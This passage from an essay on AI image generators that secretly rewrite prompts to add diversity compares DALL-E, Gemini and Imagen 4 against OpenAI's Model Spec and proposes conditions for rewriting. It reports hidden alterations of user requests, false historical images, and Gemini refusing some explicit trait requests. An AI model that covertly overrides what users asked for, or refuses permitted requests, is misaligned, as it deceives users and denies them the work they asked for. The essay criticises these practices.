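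### What OpenAI's own rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Neither developers nor users can override a system-level rule. Guidelines are at the lowest level, and even hints from context can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level, "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic".

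This ranking would solve part of the problem with diversity instructions. If such an instruction were a guideline, the date in "German soldiers in 1943" would override it, and no one would have to write an exception. The instruction could still override even a user's explicit wording if it were a system-level rule.

OpenAI commits to telling people the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour in products such as ChatGPT. It promises further transparency when it significantly adapts that behaviour, for instance through system messages, and especially when fundamental human rights could be involved. A hidden instruction about the race and sex of people in pictures would plausibly count as a significant adaptation.

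However, the commitment covers only rules and reasons, so OpenAI could apparently meet it by publishing the rule without showing anyone a revised prompt. In Bovens' terms, that is transparency of the type, not the token. OpenAI encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, so the maker of the greeting-card app could keep its own rule secret. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the document.

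The *Model Spec* also warns against acting on wrong assumptions about what users want. If someone asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop", the assistant shouldn't delete all the files. It should consider which actions depend on guesses about the user's goals, and ask when appropriate. Depicting someone with the wrong ancestry does less damage than deleting a file, but the mistake is similar because the software treats its guess as part of the instruction.

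OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false premises, a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and smaller edits. As OpenAI describes them, the first two changes are not about rewritten requests.

### The cases side by side

The table compares three corrections with the rewriting step in Google's Imagen 4, which mainly served to improve pictures. Google never confirmed that Gemini rewrote prompts, so the Gemini column is based partly on outside accounts.

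| | DALL-E 2, 2022 | DALL-E 3, 2023 | Gemini, February 2024 | Imagen 4 for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the request open? | Yes, according to OpenAI, though one user report suggests otherwise | Mostly, but it also replaced famous names | Often not, because a date or place settled the answer | Mostly |
| Effect on accuracy | Unknown for historical requests | Worse for historical events when testers added diversity instructions | False pictures of senators and soldiers | Clichés about some countries |
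| Notice | Of a "technique", not of added words | Of detailed prompts and work on bias, not of the rule | None at launch | Yes, in a technical guide |
| Could people see the change? | No | Developers could | No | Developers could, for prompts under 30 words |
| Override | Naming the trait | Naming the trait | Naming the trait, though Gemini refused some such requests | An off switch, and editing in the web console |
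| Who was meant to benefit? | Underrepresented groups and viewers | The same, and users who wanted better pictures | The same, and users around the world | Mainly the user |

OpenAI and Google also benefited from their corrections, because embarrassingly skewed outputs are bad for business. This doesn't make the corrections wrong, but it is a reason not to take a company's word that a secret rule serves the public.

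Gemini's correction was the worst of the three. All three were poorly disclosed, but Gemini also gave users false pictures, which they sometimes couldn't fix by writing more specific prompts.

Google let users turn off rewriting that was meant to help them, though they would probably have accepted it anyway. The corrections made for other people's benefit needed more openness and user control, but came with less of both.

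### Conditions for rewriting without asking

Taken together, the arguments suggest that a developer may add details about people without asking first if it meets these conditions:

- The request is still open once the software has considered the facts, the context and everything the user specified.
- The developer can state which mix of people it is aiming for and why, and has tested whether the rule produces it.
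- The company publishes the rule where ordinary users can find it.
- Users can see what the rule added to their own request.
- Users can remove the addition easily, and the software then leaves it out.

The first condition matters most, and disclosure can't make up for breaking it. A label reading "Added: Black, female" under a picture of the Senate in 1850 would disclose the change but wouldn't make the picture accurate.

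The last two conditions allow limited exceptions. Where no revised prompt exists, published counts can take its place. Safety edits can remain compulsory, because preventing serious harm is a better reason to overrule a user than improving an average.

Adding a short line under the picture takes little effort, so it isn't excessive even for a choice as trivial as the sex of a firefighter on a slide. Saghai argues that many everyday choices matter so little to a self-determining life that public authorities pursuing a legitimate health goal may influence them quite strongly. The firefighter's sex is surely one of those choices, but a company isn't a public authority.

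### "A firefighter"

This request is open because the user hasn't named a person, place or date, and a man or a woman would fit equally well. The developer may aim for the workforce's actual gender split, an even split or something in between, as long as it says which.

A hidden rule that rewrites a request for a picture of a firefighter wrongs the user only slightly, since most people who make that request will be satisfied with either a man or a woman. It is still wrong, because the developer could easily have disclosed it. Ideally, the software would show several firefighters, including men and women, and label any traits it added so that the user can remove them. It doesn't need to ask first. If the user then picks a man, the software should treat that as a clear preference and follow it for the rest of the conversation.

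### "German soldiers in 1943"

No diversity instruction should apply here, because the prompt refers to a real army at a particular time. An ordinary picture of its soldiers should show white men. Inventing diversity is especially bad when the army served a racist state, because the picture would hide that racism.

The facts can be more varied than a simple rule allows. The German military also recruited Indian, Arab and Central Asian soldiers, so a request for one of those units should produce images of them. A step that looks up who took part, like the one Wan and colleagues tested, would handle such requests better than an instruction to draw only white people in every European scene before 1950.

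A novelist may want a mixed German army for an alternative history. If the prompt makes that clear, the software should draw it, with a label marking the picture as invented. The user has then chosen the inaccuracy and can explain it to readers.

### "My grandmother's wedding in Lagos"

The grandmother in this request is a particular woman and the wedding presumably took place, although the request seems to leave even more open than the others because it doesn't include a decade, a religion or a description of anybody. The user may know what the grandmother looked like, but the developer doesn't and couldn't find out from Wikipedia.

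A rule that mixed ancestries across the guests would be a mistake because it would put strangers into a family's history. It would also do little for anyone else, since the picture is probably for the family. A target based on American statistics would be absurd. If the software has to guess, it should draw Nigerian people, though that could be wrong, since people of many backgrounds have married in Lagos.

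Rewriting for quality could also go wrong, because added details improve this picture only if they are right. A language model might add "traditional" clothing when the bride may have worn a white dress in a church, or changed clothes between two ceremonies.

The software should therefore ask before it draws. A short question about when the wedding took place, what kind of ceremony it was and what the couple looked like would help more than any default, and the user could upload a photograph instead of answering. If the product cannot ask, it should add as little as possible to the request, show what it added and make the picture easy to correct.
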